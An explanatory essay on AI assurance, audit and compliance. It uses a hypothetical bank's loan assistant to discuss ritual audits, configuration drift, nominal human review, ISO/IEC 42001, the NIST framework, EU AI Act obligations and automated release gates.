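# Keeping AI governance tied to real systems: methods of risk evaluation, audit and assurance

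## What AI assurance is and where it can lose touch with the system

AI assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence so that other people have good reason to trust a claim about an AI system or the organisation behind it. The claim may be narrow, such as that a translation tool keeps no copy of the documents it handles, or broad, such as that a company manages the risks of everything it builds. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2024), a UK government guide, traces the word to accountancy. It divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating what the measurements mean for risk, and communicating the result to the people who must decide whether to rely on the system. The aim is justified trust, meaning trust based on reliable evidence, because people can also trust a system for no good reason or distrust one that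 works well.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the British market, which was worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It also acknowledges that the quality of what these companies sell is "currently unclear".

Several related terms overlap with assurance. Governance is the wider set of laws, policies, institutions and norms through which people make decisions about AI. A control is any measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers, a human review, or a check that a new version must pass before release. An evaluation is a test or study that measures what a model or system can do or tends to do. An audit examines a system or organisation against stated claims, rules or criteria. Auditors often use evaluations, but they also read records and interview staff. An evaluation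 need not be part of an audit or have a pass mark. For example, a researcher who only counts how often a model invents legal citations has evaluated the model but not audited it.

Writers in the field use "audit" and "assurance" inconsistently. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "audit" for an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after release and to find faults. They use "assurance" for a more constructive examination of both the outcomes and the process that led to them, at any point from design onwards. They acknowledge that other researchers call much the same thing an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their audit of a company that builds the most capable models includes governance records, staff interviews and security, and an "assurance level" is the degree of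 confidence that the audit's conclusions deserve. *Audit Cards* (2025), by contrast, uses "audit" for a formalised evaluation of a model or system. The papers also differ on whether an audit must be independent. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) includes independence in its definition, while Kim and colleagues allow that a company can audit itself.

*The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, defines assurance more broadly still, to include managing risks as well as finding and assessing them. This matters because someone who both manages a risk and vouches for its management is assessing their own work. Because definitions vary, "audited" on a sales page can refer to a single batch of model tests or to months of work inside a company. A buyer has to ask what the auditor examined, against which criteria and with what access.

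### A fixed standard or an open question

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the UK government's advisory body on data and AI, drew a more useful distinction that cuts across these labels. Its *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) separates compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing set of standards, from risk assurance, which starts from an open question about how the system works and what harm it could do.

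A hypothetical bank uses an AI assistant that reads each loan application and recommends accepting or refusing it. The bank requires a person to review every refusal. An assessor doing compliance assurance would check whether the records name a reviewer for each refusal. An assessor doing risk assurance would ask how the bank might still refuse people who could have repaid, and might notice that nobody reviews the acceptances, so the bank could lend to someone who cannot afford the loan without a person checking the decision.

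CDEI classes certification, compliance audits and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement) as compliance assurance, and impact assessments, bias audits and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) as risk assurance. It argues that compliance assurance needs independent third parties because its value lies in letting strangers rely on the result. Risk assurance needs judgement and knowledge of the setting, which the organisation's own staff may have more of, so outsiders can help but CDEI does not require them. It recommends that developers do the open-ended work themselves and then let an external body test it.

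CDEI warned that people were already using each kind of assurance for the other's purpose, expecting impact assessments to prove compliance and audits to achieve far more ambitious goals than comparison with a standard. A compliance check is as good as its standard, so it isn't necessarily shallower than risk work. If the bank's standard required reviewers to catch nine out of ten deliberately planted wrong refusals, a simple comparison with that standard would expose a useless review. Such standards are scarce. CDEI doubted in 2021 that the standards bodies were aiming for unambiguous, measurable requirements, and in 2025 the UK government still described technical standards for AI and its assurance as developing.

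### The model, the product, its use and the organisation

An assessor also has to settle what to examine. At the bank there are at least four candidates.

- The model is the trained software that turns an application into a recommendation. The bank may well have bought it.
- The product is the model plus everything the bank's engineers put around it: written instructions, a link to credit records, filters, the screen on which the recommendation appears. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology illustrates the difference with GPT-4, a model, and ChatGPT, a system built on it.
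- The product in use includes the loan officers and reviewers, with their workload, their targets and their habits.
- The organisation is the bank itself, whose managers set those targets, hire the reviewers and can switch the assistant off.

A finding about one of these does not carry over to the next, and Brundage and colleagues call assuming that it does an abstraction error. The same model can behave quite differently after an engineer edits its instructions, loosens a filter or gives it a new tool. The step from product to use is harder to see. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) use consumer lending to argue that governance should apply to the "AI system-in-use", the tool together with the work practices, supervision and authority around it. They compare a conventional model that scores loan risk with a language-model "copilot" that helps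 the bank's underwriters, the staff who decide on loans. A bank already knows how to monitor the score's thresholds and error rates. The copilot is officially advisory, but it may shape which facts an underwriter notices and how the reasons for a decision are written, and its role in the decision can grow while its accuracy stays constant.

### From rule to outcome

A rule reaches an applicant through a series of steps, usually handled by different people. The table lists these steps for the bank's rule and the evidence that would show each one is sound.

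| Link | At the bank | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A person reviews every refusal | The wording, and a statement of the harm it should prevent |
| Company policy | The lending manual gives the task to a review team | An approved text with a named owner and definitions of "refusal" and "review" |
| Control | The loan software holds each recommended refusal until a reviewer confirms or overturns it | The design, and a test that tries to send out a refusal without a reviewer |
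| Actual configuration | The live software applies the hold to every branch, loan type and version of the assistant | Settings taken from the live system, and a log of changes |
| Daily operation | Two reviewers work through the queue | Time per case, what the reviewers opened, how many planted errors they caught |
| Outcome | Fewer creditworthy people get a refusal | A careful second decision on a random sample of cases, complaints, appeals |

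*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) defines assurance evidence as material that demonstrates which controls exist, whether they executed and with what effect. Each of these is much harder to demonstrate than the one before. A document is enough to show that a control exists, and logs can show that it ran, but showing its effect takes something close to an experiment. If the control is a review at a bank, for example, the bank has to find out what would have happened to the same applicants without the review.

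The connection between assurance and the system can break at any point. Suppose the manual defines a refusal as any case that the assistant labels "refuse". The assistant can also ask for more documents, and some applicants will then give up. They get neither a loan nor a review, though no one has broken the policy. Or suppose the control works as designed until an engineer moves small online loans to a newer version of the assistant and forgets to connect the hold. This is configuration drift, a change that makes the deployed system differ from the one someone assessed. An auditor who read the manual and watched a demonstration in March would have no way of knowing in June that the system had changed.

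Standards often specify what a control must achieve but not how. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, which includes a control to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions" but leaves the mechanism to whoever builds the system. This is reasonable, because a standard that prescribed software would soon be out of date. But the paper also describes how ownership is then split between a product team that has the model, engineers who have the infrastructure, and a compliance department that has the policy. After a disputed decision, none of them can reconstruct who authorised it.

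### Fifty-eight seconds per refusal

Suppose every link down to the configuration is sound. The assistant recommends 1,000 refusals a day, the software holds all of them, and two reviewers work eight hours each. That gives them about 58 seconds per case, with no breaks, meetings or phone calls to applicants. In that time, a reviewer has to open the file, read the assistant's fluent explanation, compare it with the applicant's income and debts, and decide whether to disagree with it.

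The log records a reviewer's name, a time and a decision for each of the 1,000 refusals, so an auditor who compares it with the rule will find no exceptions. This is tick-box compliance, where the bank meets the wording of the requirement but its decisions are much the same as they would have been without it.

The review may still be useful despite the short average time. Perhaps 800 of the refusals are plain cases, such as applicants below the legal age, and take 20 seconds each. The other 200 would then get about three and a half minutes each, which might be enough to catch a misread payslip. The share of refusals that reviewers overturn doesn't show whether the review works either. If they overturn three in a thousand, the assistant may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving its refusals without checking them. The bank can find out which by slipping in cases that it knows to be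 wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch, or by giving experienced staff a random sample and an hour for each case. The rule requires neither test, so a bank that wants only to comply has no reason to run them.

The allegations against the American health insurer Cigna go much further than the example of the invented bank. Cigna used a system called PxDx to refuse around 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, allegedly spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). The legal dispute was partly about whether this counted as the individual review that California law requires. Former Cigna doctors confirmed to ProPublica, which investigated the system, that doctors used it to reject claims quickly. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

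*What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats a decision as solely automated when there is no *meaningful* human involvement. Under that test, a refusal may still count as solely automated even if a reviewer clicked to approve it. There is little evidence on what happens in practice. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI reported checking its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and the hypothetical bank could truthfully count itself in the 84%.

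People need the authority to repair the link, as well as the awareness that it needs repair. If a proper review needed ten minutes, the bank would need 21 reviewers instead of two, and the two reviewers cannot hire the other 19. Simons and Broniatowski examined this kind of obstacle in a simulation. They gave the language model GPT-5.5 a widely used voluntary guide, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and had it answer lending problems in the role of one of four employees, from a senior executive down to the person in charge of the system. In all 120 answers, the model turned the framework into sensible local tasks. A language model used as a scorer rated 57 answers as improving what the organisation could see, decide or correct, and only 22 as offering a plausible way to reduce the risk itself.

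All 30 answers from the executive's position passed the first of these tests, but only three of the 30 from the system owner's position did. Simons and Broniatowski attribute the gap to authority rather than better reasoning. In the case most similar to the loan assistant, a copilot that underwriters had come to rely on too heavily, none of the 20 answers reached a reduction in risk. Because a language model both wrote and scored the answers, the results don't show how often real banks fail. They are consistent with the bank's situation, where the people who see the 58 seconds can't change them.

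Proposals for keeping assurance connected to the system start from different places. Sceptics expect organisations to turn almost any requirement into ritual compliance, where they carry out checks without changing the system. Advocates of management systems want roles, procedures and review cycles through which the bank would notice that two reviewers are too few and do something about it. Safety engineers start with the harm, look for the ways a wrongful refusal could happen, and ask the bank to argue from evidence that it has dealt with each. Those who favour independent audits want outsiders to have access to the live settings, internal records and staff, because a company has reasons to present its paperwork instead. Others put most weight on monitoring, since the queue of 1,000 cases exists only once the assistant is in use.

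## The sceptical view: how audits and compliance become ritual

Sceptics of audit regard the bank with 58 seconds per refusal as the normal case. They argue that an organisation that has to show it manages a risk will produce whatever an outsider can check, and that the outsider will learn to accept it, without anyone having to lie. The argument is older than AI governance, and most of the evidence for it comes from accountancy, employment discrimination and privacy.

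### Why auditors end up reading paperwork

The accounting scholar Michael Power made the best-known case that audits become ritual in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditing had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment, and Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability.

Power described a practical difficulty. An auditor with two weeks at a hospital can't watch doctors treat thousands of patients, so the auditor checks how the hospital checks itself, such as whether it has a procedure and whether someone signed to say they followed it. The hospital therefore writes procedures, appoints people to look after them and keeps records that an outsider can follow. This makes it auditable, which is different from treating patients well, and a good audit report may be evidence only that the hospital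 is auditable.

A 2011 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American privacy regulator, required Google to have an independent assessor review its privacy programme roughly every two years. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, examined a redacted copy of the first report. The assessor concluded, in words that closely followed the order, that Google had a process for identifying foreseeable privacy risks, and cited Google's answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. It based its conclusion that Google's controls worked well enough on a description of the programme attached to a statement by Google's management. The full report may have contained more evidence, but the public version gave readers no independent reason to believe its conclusions.

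### How companies come to define compliance

Power explained why auditors settle for records, and the sociologist Lauren Edelman explained why courts might do the same. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't specify what offices or procedures employers needed to comply, so employers worked that out themselves. They wrote anti-discrimination policies, set up grievance procedures and opened equal opportunity offices, copying each other until these measures became the accepted form of compliance. Their lawyers then presented the measures to judges as evidence of fair treatment. Edelman called this process *legal endogeneity*, because the law's meaning comes from the organisations it is supposed to govern. A policy or office that only signals respect for the law is symbolic compliance.

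Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, where a judge inferred fair treatment from the presence of a policy or procedure without asking whether it worked. Deference rose over the period and was most likely when the plaintiff had little power, and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motive.

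In a follow-up study, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) analysed 989 judicial opinions, controlling for differences in the plaintiffs, courts and claims. Each time a judge accepted a structure such as a grievance procedure without examining it, the plaintiff's odds of winning at least part of the case were about two-thirds lower. An even chance of winning would fall to about one in four. The drop was only slightly larger when the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate.

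The judges may have made up their minds first and mentioned the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues could not observe the judges' reasoning, so they cannot rule this out, but they give two reasons to doubt it. The effect was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour plaintiffs. It also appeared in 450 opinions on employers' requests to end a case before trial, where judges are not allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favour. Applying these findings to AI is an analogy, but a reasonable one, because a judge can't directly observe a model's safety or a manager's motive.

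Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and compliance staff and found the earlier stages of the same process in privacy law. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, is concerned with risks to the people whose data a company holds, but lawyers told Waldman that corporate risk programmes often turned into efforts to protect the company from fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Of 13 compliance professionals, 11 agreed with an executive who said "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". This is a small sample, and Waldman acknowledged that it was too early to tell how far courts would defer to privacy paperwork.

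### Audit washing and safety washing

Writers on AI use the term *audit washing* for a related problem, in which a weak audit lends credibility to a system that doesn't deserve it. *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) raised the concern as governments were adopting or considering compulsory audits of algorithms. According to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices*, it warned that bad audits are at best meaningless and at worst draw attention away from harms or even excuse them. *Safety washing* is the equivalent for claims about safety, and *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer's internal audits easily become safety washing.

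An audit can fail to serve its purpose even when the auditor is careful. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence. It attributes part of the problem to the wording of the auditing standard, which can allow an audit to comply without producing what the standard's creators wanted.

Most of these writers want better audits, so they are less pessimistic than Power or Edelman. But their complaints help show at least six ways a reasonable requirement for an AI system can turn into a ritual.

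**The company decides whether the rule applies.** Suppose a law requires audits of systems that make lending decisions. A bank's lawyers classify its assistant as "decision support" because a person clicks to confirm each refusal. They file a memo, and the bank commissions no audit, though one might have shown that the reviewers confirm almost every refusal. A narrow law makes this easier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) judges that New York City's law on hiring tools was too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

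**An easy measure replaces a measure of the actual risk.** Suppose a company wants to show that its companion chatbot responds safely to users who mention self-harm. Its testers send 500 single messages and rate 98% of the replies as safe. The test is easy to run and produces a number for the report. But the greater danger may be that the chatbot's replies gradually become more indulgent when a user talks to it every night for two months, and testing single messages can't detect that. Once managers set a target of 99%, engineers will work on replies to single messages rather than on long conversations. Waldman compares the same tendency in privacy programmes to teaching to the test.

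Compliance staff often can't stop a release. Research reviewed by Krieger and colleagues found that employers often gave their equal opportunity offices no real authority to change discriminatory behaviour. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". A former chief privacy officer told Waldman that a chief executive could sideline a privacy office that pushed too hard. At an AI company, a safety team might receive a new model on Thursday, find on Friday that it writes convincing scam emails, and learn that the launch is still on Monday. If the team records its finding in a memo, an auditor can later truthfully report that a safety review took place, even though it didn't delay the launch. Manheim and colleagues contrast AI with crewed spaceflight, where changes in management gave lower-level staff more power to veto a decision.

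**The documents describe an earlier version of the system.** Manheim and colleagues point out that ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in less than a year and also gained the ability to interpret and generate images. After configuration drift on this scale, an auditor can't bring the audit up to date by repeating the old tests, because tests written for a text-only product contain no images.

**The company chooses its auditor.** A firm that sells software for scoring job interviews can ask three auditors for proposals and hire the one that plans the fewest tests. Customers see the report but not the two proposals that included more tests. This choice matters even if payment never affects an auditor's judgement. A company may also influence the tests or know their contents in advance. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had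 undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers. Even a developer that never trains a model on such questions could use them to choose which version to present, and the score would overstate the model's general ability.

**A clean audit report discourages further questions.** Suppose a bank refuses an applicant, who complains to the regulator. The bank sends the regulator an audit that found no exceptions, and an official with 40 other complaints moves on to the next. Waldman argues that such records put individuals and regulators on the defensive and may dissuade them from using their powers. The law can add to this effect, since an audit can be a prerequisite for immunity from liability, as Goodman and Trehu (2023) observe in *Algorithmic Auditing*. Legislators who grant immunity on those terms commit judges in advance to the deference that Edelman describes.

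### What sceptics would prefer

The alternatives aim to put pressure on the product, or to give the power to ask questions to someone the company doesn't control.

Waldman favours liability, including a version of product liability for technology whose design fails to protect privacy, and a right for individuals to sue. A company would then be liable for the design itself, however complete its records were. Waldman credits private lawsuits with seat belts, stronger car frames and protection against side impacts. But liability depends on the courts, where Edelman and colleagues found the deference. Waldman accepts this, and adds that judges often want proof of a concrete financial loss and that litigation tends to favour wealthy companies. The applicant whom the bank wrongly refused might also struggle to prove that the assistant caused the refusal.

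A regulator with powers of inspection can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. Manheim and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which regularly inspects drug manufacturers and publishes the results. An inspector who can open the bank's live software depends much less on the files that the bank selects. But such powers require money and staff. Waldman writes that the FTC averages no more than ten privacy settlements a year, and that it had not used its cumbersome procedure for writing general rules in decades. Though sceptical of current practice, Waldman would keep a place for audits, replacing the FTC's assessments with intensive independent audits. Waldman would also give the agency an easier way to make rules and hold executives personally answerable for misleading it.

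Affected people could have rights short of a lawsuit, such as the right to be told why they were refused and to have someone with enough time decide their case again. Each appeal would test the bank on a real case that it didn't choose. These rights help only people who know that a decision went against them and have the energy to contest it. The applicants who gave up when the assistant asked for more documents would not appeal. Waldman makes a similar criticism of online consent, where companies meet their obligations by presenting users with more choices than anyone could manage.

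Journalists and researchers can also examine systems without an invitation. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, credits outside investigations, including ProPublica's 2016 work on risk scores in criminal sentencing, with a pivotal role in spurring advocacy about AI's harms. It also notes that later audit policy created business for a new audit industry. Unlike a commercial auditor with a client, a reporter picks the target and publishes the result. Raji, Xu and colleagues argue in *Outsider Oversight* that AI policy has neglected what other fields have learned about letting third parties take part effectively. Without access, though, a reporter can test the bank's public application form but can't see the reviewers' queue.

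### The case for routine documents

Defenders of compliance work reply that dull records become useful later. At the bank, an investigator could work out the 58 seconds from the review log. When a policy has a named owner, a court knows whom to question. The people a company hires to fill in forms may also come to care about the subject, and they have a reason to raise it in meetings.

Some of the sceptics' own evidence supports this reply. In the study by Krieger and colleagues, plaintiffs were much more likely to win when judges examined an employer's procedures and found them inadequate. Judges did so about half as often as they deferred to the procedures. An inadequate procedure became evidence for the employee, though a judge who calls a procedure inadequate is already partway to ruling against the employer. The same article reviews research which found that specific hiring or promotion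 goals that employers would have to account for increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little.

One chief privacy officer told Ari Waldman that specific legal requirements would make it much easier to argue for privacy, because executives would hear that they had no choice. Waldman grants that the threat of a fine of 4% of global revenue helps make privacy a priority. The interviewer in TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview* accepts much of Waldman's critique but considers many privacy programmes "generally a good thing". Goodman and Trehu note that audits can provide a basis for enforcing consumer protection law, so a report that protects a company in one case could be used against it in another.

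Power has also narrowed the original claim. Power's *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) accepts that auditing doesn't inherently undermine the values of the work it examines and may even enhance them. Power's *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) discusses critics' complaints that the original book concentrated on the UK, lacked a theory of how the effects persist, and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", meaning that it chose cases because they showed the effect under study. A collection of hollow audits can't show what share of all audits are hollow. Edelman's work leaves a similar gap, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of her 2016 book, asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective.

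### What would separate the two accounts

Both sides expect a new rule to produce more policies, audits and compliance officers, so counting these can't show which side is right. A useful study would measure how the system itself performs. Suppose a law required audits of loan assistants at banks above a certain size. Researchers could compare banks just above the threshold with banks just below it, before and after the law took effect. To estimate the rate of wrongful refusals, experienced staff would re-decide a random sample of refused applications that the banks had no part in choosing. Sceptics would expect the larger banks to produce more paperwork, but their rate of wrongful refusals to change no more than at the smaller banks. Defenders would expect the rate to fall further at the larger banks, and some of that fall to be traceable to audit findings that led a bank to hire reviewers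 or delay a release.

If researchers found no difference early on, this would count only partly against the defenders, who expect some records to matter years later, when something has gone wrong. Researchers would also need to follow the files into complaints, investigations and lawsuits. If the sceptics are right, companies will mostly be the ones to present the documents, and questions will then stop. If the defenders are right, investigators, complainants and the companies' own staff will use the documents to force changes to the system.

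## Management systems: governing the process by which AI is built and run

Advocates of management systems accept much of Power's account of auditing. An outsider who examines a company's documented roles, procedures and review cycles for AI risk is checking how the company checks itself. The advocates think this is the right thing to examine, as long as the company's own checks cover the software itself.

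The best argument for management systems is that AI can change faster than auditors can test it. Suppose a bank updates its loan assistant every week, and an auditor needs six weeks to test it thoroughly. The bank will have replaced the tested version six times before the report arrives, and a yearly audit will cover one version out of 52. Next month's applicants will use a version that nobody can test yet. But an auditor can find out how the bank handled the last 52 versions: which faults it found before release, which ones customers found first, how long repairs took and whether any faults came back. A bank that found 30 faults in a year and fixed most of them within a week gives better grounds for trusting its next version than a bank that reports none.

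The auditor can test directly whether the release process catches errors by putting a deliberately faulty version through it in a safe copy of the system. A process that reliably catches errors in a text assistant may still miss new kinds of error once the assistant starts reading photographs of payslips. Its record on past versions is therefore the best guide to future ones when changes are small and frequent. After a large change, the bank also needs to test the product again.

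### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for AI management systems. To conform, an organisation must run a repeating cycle of planning, operating, checking and correcting, and keep evidence that it did so. The standard sets no maximum error rate for any product.

The bank would first define the scope, which is the part of its business that the management system covers. It might choose "AI used in retail lending". A scope of "AI governance at head office" would be less useful because it could leave out the loan assistant. Senior managers would then approve an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide staff and money.

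To assess risk, the bank first decides how to judge likelihood and severity and which risks it will accept, then looks for what could go wrong. The standard also requires an assessment of each system's possible effects on individuals and society, so the bank can't consider only its own losses. If the bank finds that reviewers might approve wrongful refusals without checking them, it has to choose controls for that risk and compare them with the 38 reference controls in the standard's Annex A, which cover subjects such as data quality, event logs and information for users. The bank records which controls it uses, and why it leaves out the others, in a statement of applicability.

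Once the controls are running, internal auditors check whether the bank follows its own procedures and the standard. If they find that reviewers have only 58 seconds per refusal, too little for the review that the bank's procedure describes, the bank has to correct the problem, look for its cause, check whether the same thing is happening elsewhere and later check whether the correction worked. The search for a cause might show that the bank hired two reviewers when the assistant refused 200 people a day, which allowed almost five minutes per case, and that nobody reconsidered the number when refusals rose to 1,000. The bank could then tie the number of reviewers to the length of the queue, which would be a stronger response than an email reminding reviewers to be thorough. The standard also requires senior managers to review audit results, so people with the authority to hire more reviewers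 learn of the problem.

Certification is optional and is done by independent certification bodies, because ISO doesn't issue certificates. The certifier normally audits in two stages, first examining the documents, then interviewing staff and sampling records to see whether the system works in practice. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers.

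### A voluntary framework and a legal duty

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, covers similar ground without a certificate. It sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and supports the other three functions.
- **Map** establishes what a system is for, who uses it and whom it could harm.
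- **Measure** tests and tracks the risks that mapping has identified.
- **Manage** decides what to do about those risks, including whether to release the system at all.

Through mapping, the bank might notice applicants who give up when the assistant asks for more documents. It would count them as part of measuring, and decide as part of managing whether a reviewer should see their cases. Under the govern function, the bank would already have settled who has the authority to make that decision.

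The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the process by which those systems are built and run. A provider is roughly a company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, includes among its examples of high-risk uses credit scoring that could deny someone a loan, so a bank that builds its own loan assistant would probably be covered.

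Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Before release, the provider has to test the system against measures and thresholds that it set in advance. Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data, changes to the system, incident reports and records, and a statement of who is responsible for what. Under the text adopted in 2024, a bank that follows EU rules on the internal governance of financial institutions automatically fulfils most of Article 17, except the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting. The provider of a lending system normally assesses its own conformity.

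These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for lending and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them in July. According to its preamble, late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance harder than expected. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

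European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities start by assuming that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, only one standard was ready as of October 2026, and the others were still in development.

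That standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, described the 2025 draft as translating Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. A company that already uses ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have to start again, because EN 18286 comes with a mapping between the Act's obligations and the company's existing system, according to *BS EN 18286:2026*, a guide from the British standards body BSI. But ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so certification to it creates no presumption of conformity.

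For now, a lender can use EN 18286 to gain a presumption that its quality management system is adequate, but no harmonised standard yet offers the same for the accuracy of its loan assistant or the quality of human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) nevertheless says that the standard "changes everything". The way these standards are developed is also disputed. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports. This matters because, as Edelman's work on symbolic compliance suggests, whoever writes a standard largely decides what compliance will mean.

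### Connecting the process to the software

A bank could follow all these procedures and still overlook the newest version of its assistant. To prevent this, engineers have to connect the management system to the software in several places.

The first is the inventory, the bank's list of its AI systems. If the compliance department compiles it by sending managers a form each year, it will contain only the systems that managers remember and recognise as AI. A better method compares the inventory with records kept for other reasons, such as bills from model suppliers, network traffic and the software that runs the bank's services. Suppose the inventory has 14 entries, the records show 17 services sending requests to a model, and 13 match. Four services are then running without an entry, and one entry may describe a system that no longer exists. The comparison should include versions, because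 an entry for version 4.2 of the loan assistant is misleading if small online loans already go to version 4.3. Even this method will miss an underwriter who pastes an applicant's details into a chatbot on a private phone.

A release gate is a step in the release software that blocks a new version unless it has passed the required tests. The gate makes delay the default, which a safety team that can only write a memo cannot do. It needs an emergency override, which should require a second person's approval and expire after a few days, and managers should see how often staff use it. The bank also has to send every relevant change through the gate, but some changes can bypass it. For example, an engineer may be able to edit the assistant's instructions on an administration page, or a supplier may update a model without changing its name. To address this, the bank can treat instructions, filters,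 tools and model versions as parts of a single release, and compare the live settings with the approved ones every night.

In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) argues that much AI governance stops at dashboards and reports, which show a problem without determining whether the system may keep running. Alsayed proposes turning test results into readiness grades and escalation levels, which could be used to allow or block deployment. The paper tries this on facial recognition systems and reports that a system can look acceptable on a single measure of fairness or performance while being too unstable to deploy with confidence. This tests the scoring method, but whether a company that used it would release fewer harmful systems remains open. Alsayed is affiliated with an assurance firm and so has an interest in the answer.

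Engineers can write some controls as automated checks. To test the rule "Every refusal must pass through the review queue", a program can generate a refusal and track where it goes. The rule "Reviewers must exercise real judgement" is not easy to automate, so the bank needs a way to measure whether they do. The bank risks checking the first rule thousands of times a day and forgetting the second.

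Finally, the bank can draw its evidence from logs instead of questionnaires. A manager who says that all refusals are reviewed may be mistaken, and an auditor who samples records can also miss the fault. If 1% of 250,000 refusals a year skip review, 2,500 people are affected, but a random sample of 25 refusals will include none of them about 78% of the time. A program can compare all 250,000 refusal letters with the review records. The letters should come from the mailing system, because the review queue has no record of refusals that bypassed it.

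Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, propose extending this to all of an organisation's AI governance. They trace a path from regulation through claim, policy, control and evidence to audit, and the audit's findings go back to management. Their framework would convert evidence from different tools into pass or fail results and combine these into a status for each claim, system and organisation, so that a failed control would count against the claim it supports.

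The evidence for the framework is thin. The paper compares it with 13 existing frameworks on the paper's own benchmark, and finds that the existing ones depend too much on documents while the new one reaches a level it calls "posture-ready". The benchmark is built around continuous, automated evidence, so it will favour a framework designed to provide that evidence. The paper also works through an example that connects the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The example shows that someone can draw these connections, but not that an organisation would catch more failures by using them.

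### One control, from clause to log entry

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding their output. The bank applies this by requiring a person to review every refusal, and the hold in its loan software enforces that rule. To test the hold, the bank's engineers write a check that runs before every release. It sends 200 invented applications that deserve a refusal through every application route and counts the refusal letters sent without a review, with a limit of zero.

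In an earlier example, an engineer moved small online loans to a newer version of the assistant and forgot to connect the hold. With the check in place, the release log would contain an entry like this:

```
9 March, 14:02    loan assistant 4.3    settings a91f
route:                  small online loans
check:                  refusal hold
test refusals:          200
sent without review:    200    (limit 0)
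result:                 RELEASE BLOCKED
```

The engineer connects the hold and runs the check again, and a second entry shows 0 out of 200 and the name of the person who approved the release. An auditor can follow the chain from Article 14 to the entry or back. The settings code identifies the exact configuration the bank tested, so the auditor can compare it with the live one.

This entry is evidence that the control operated on 9 March, but not that it is well designed, meaning that it would reduce the risk if it always worked as intended. Lupo and colleagues call a well-designed control "adequate" and one that has been shown to work "effective". Auditors of computer services make a similar distinction in SOC 2 reports, a common type of assurance report on a supplier's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they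 operated over a period of months.

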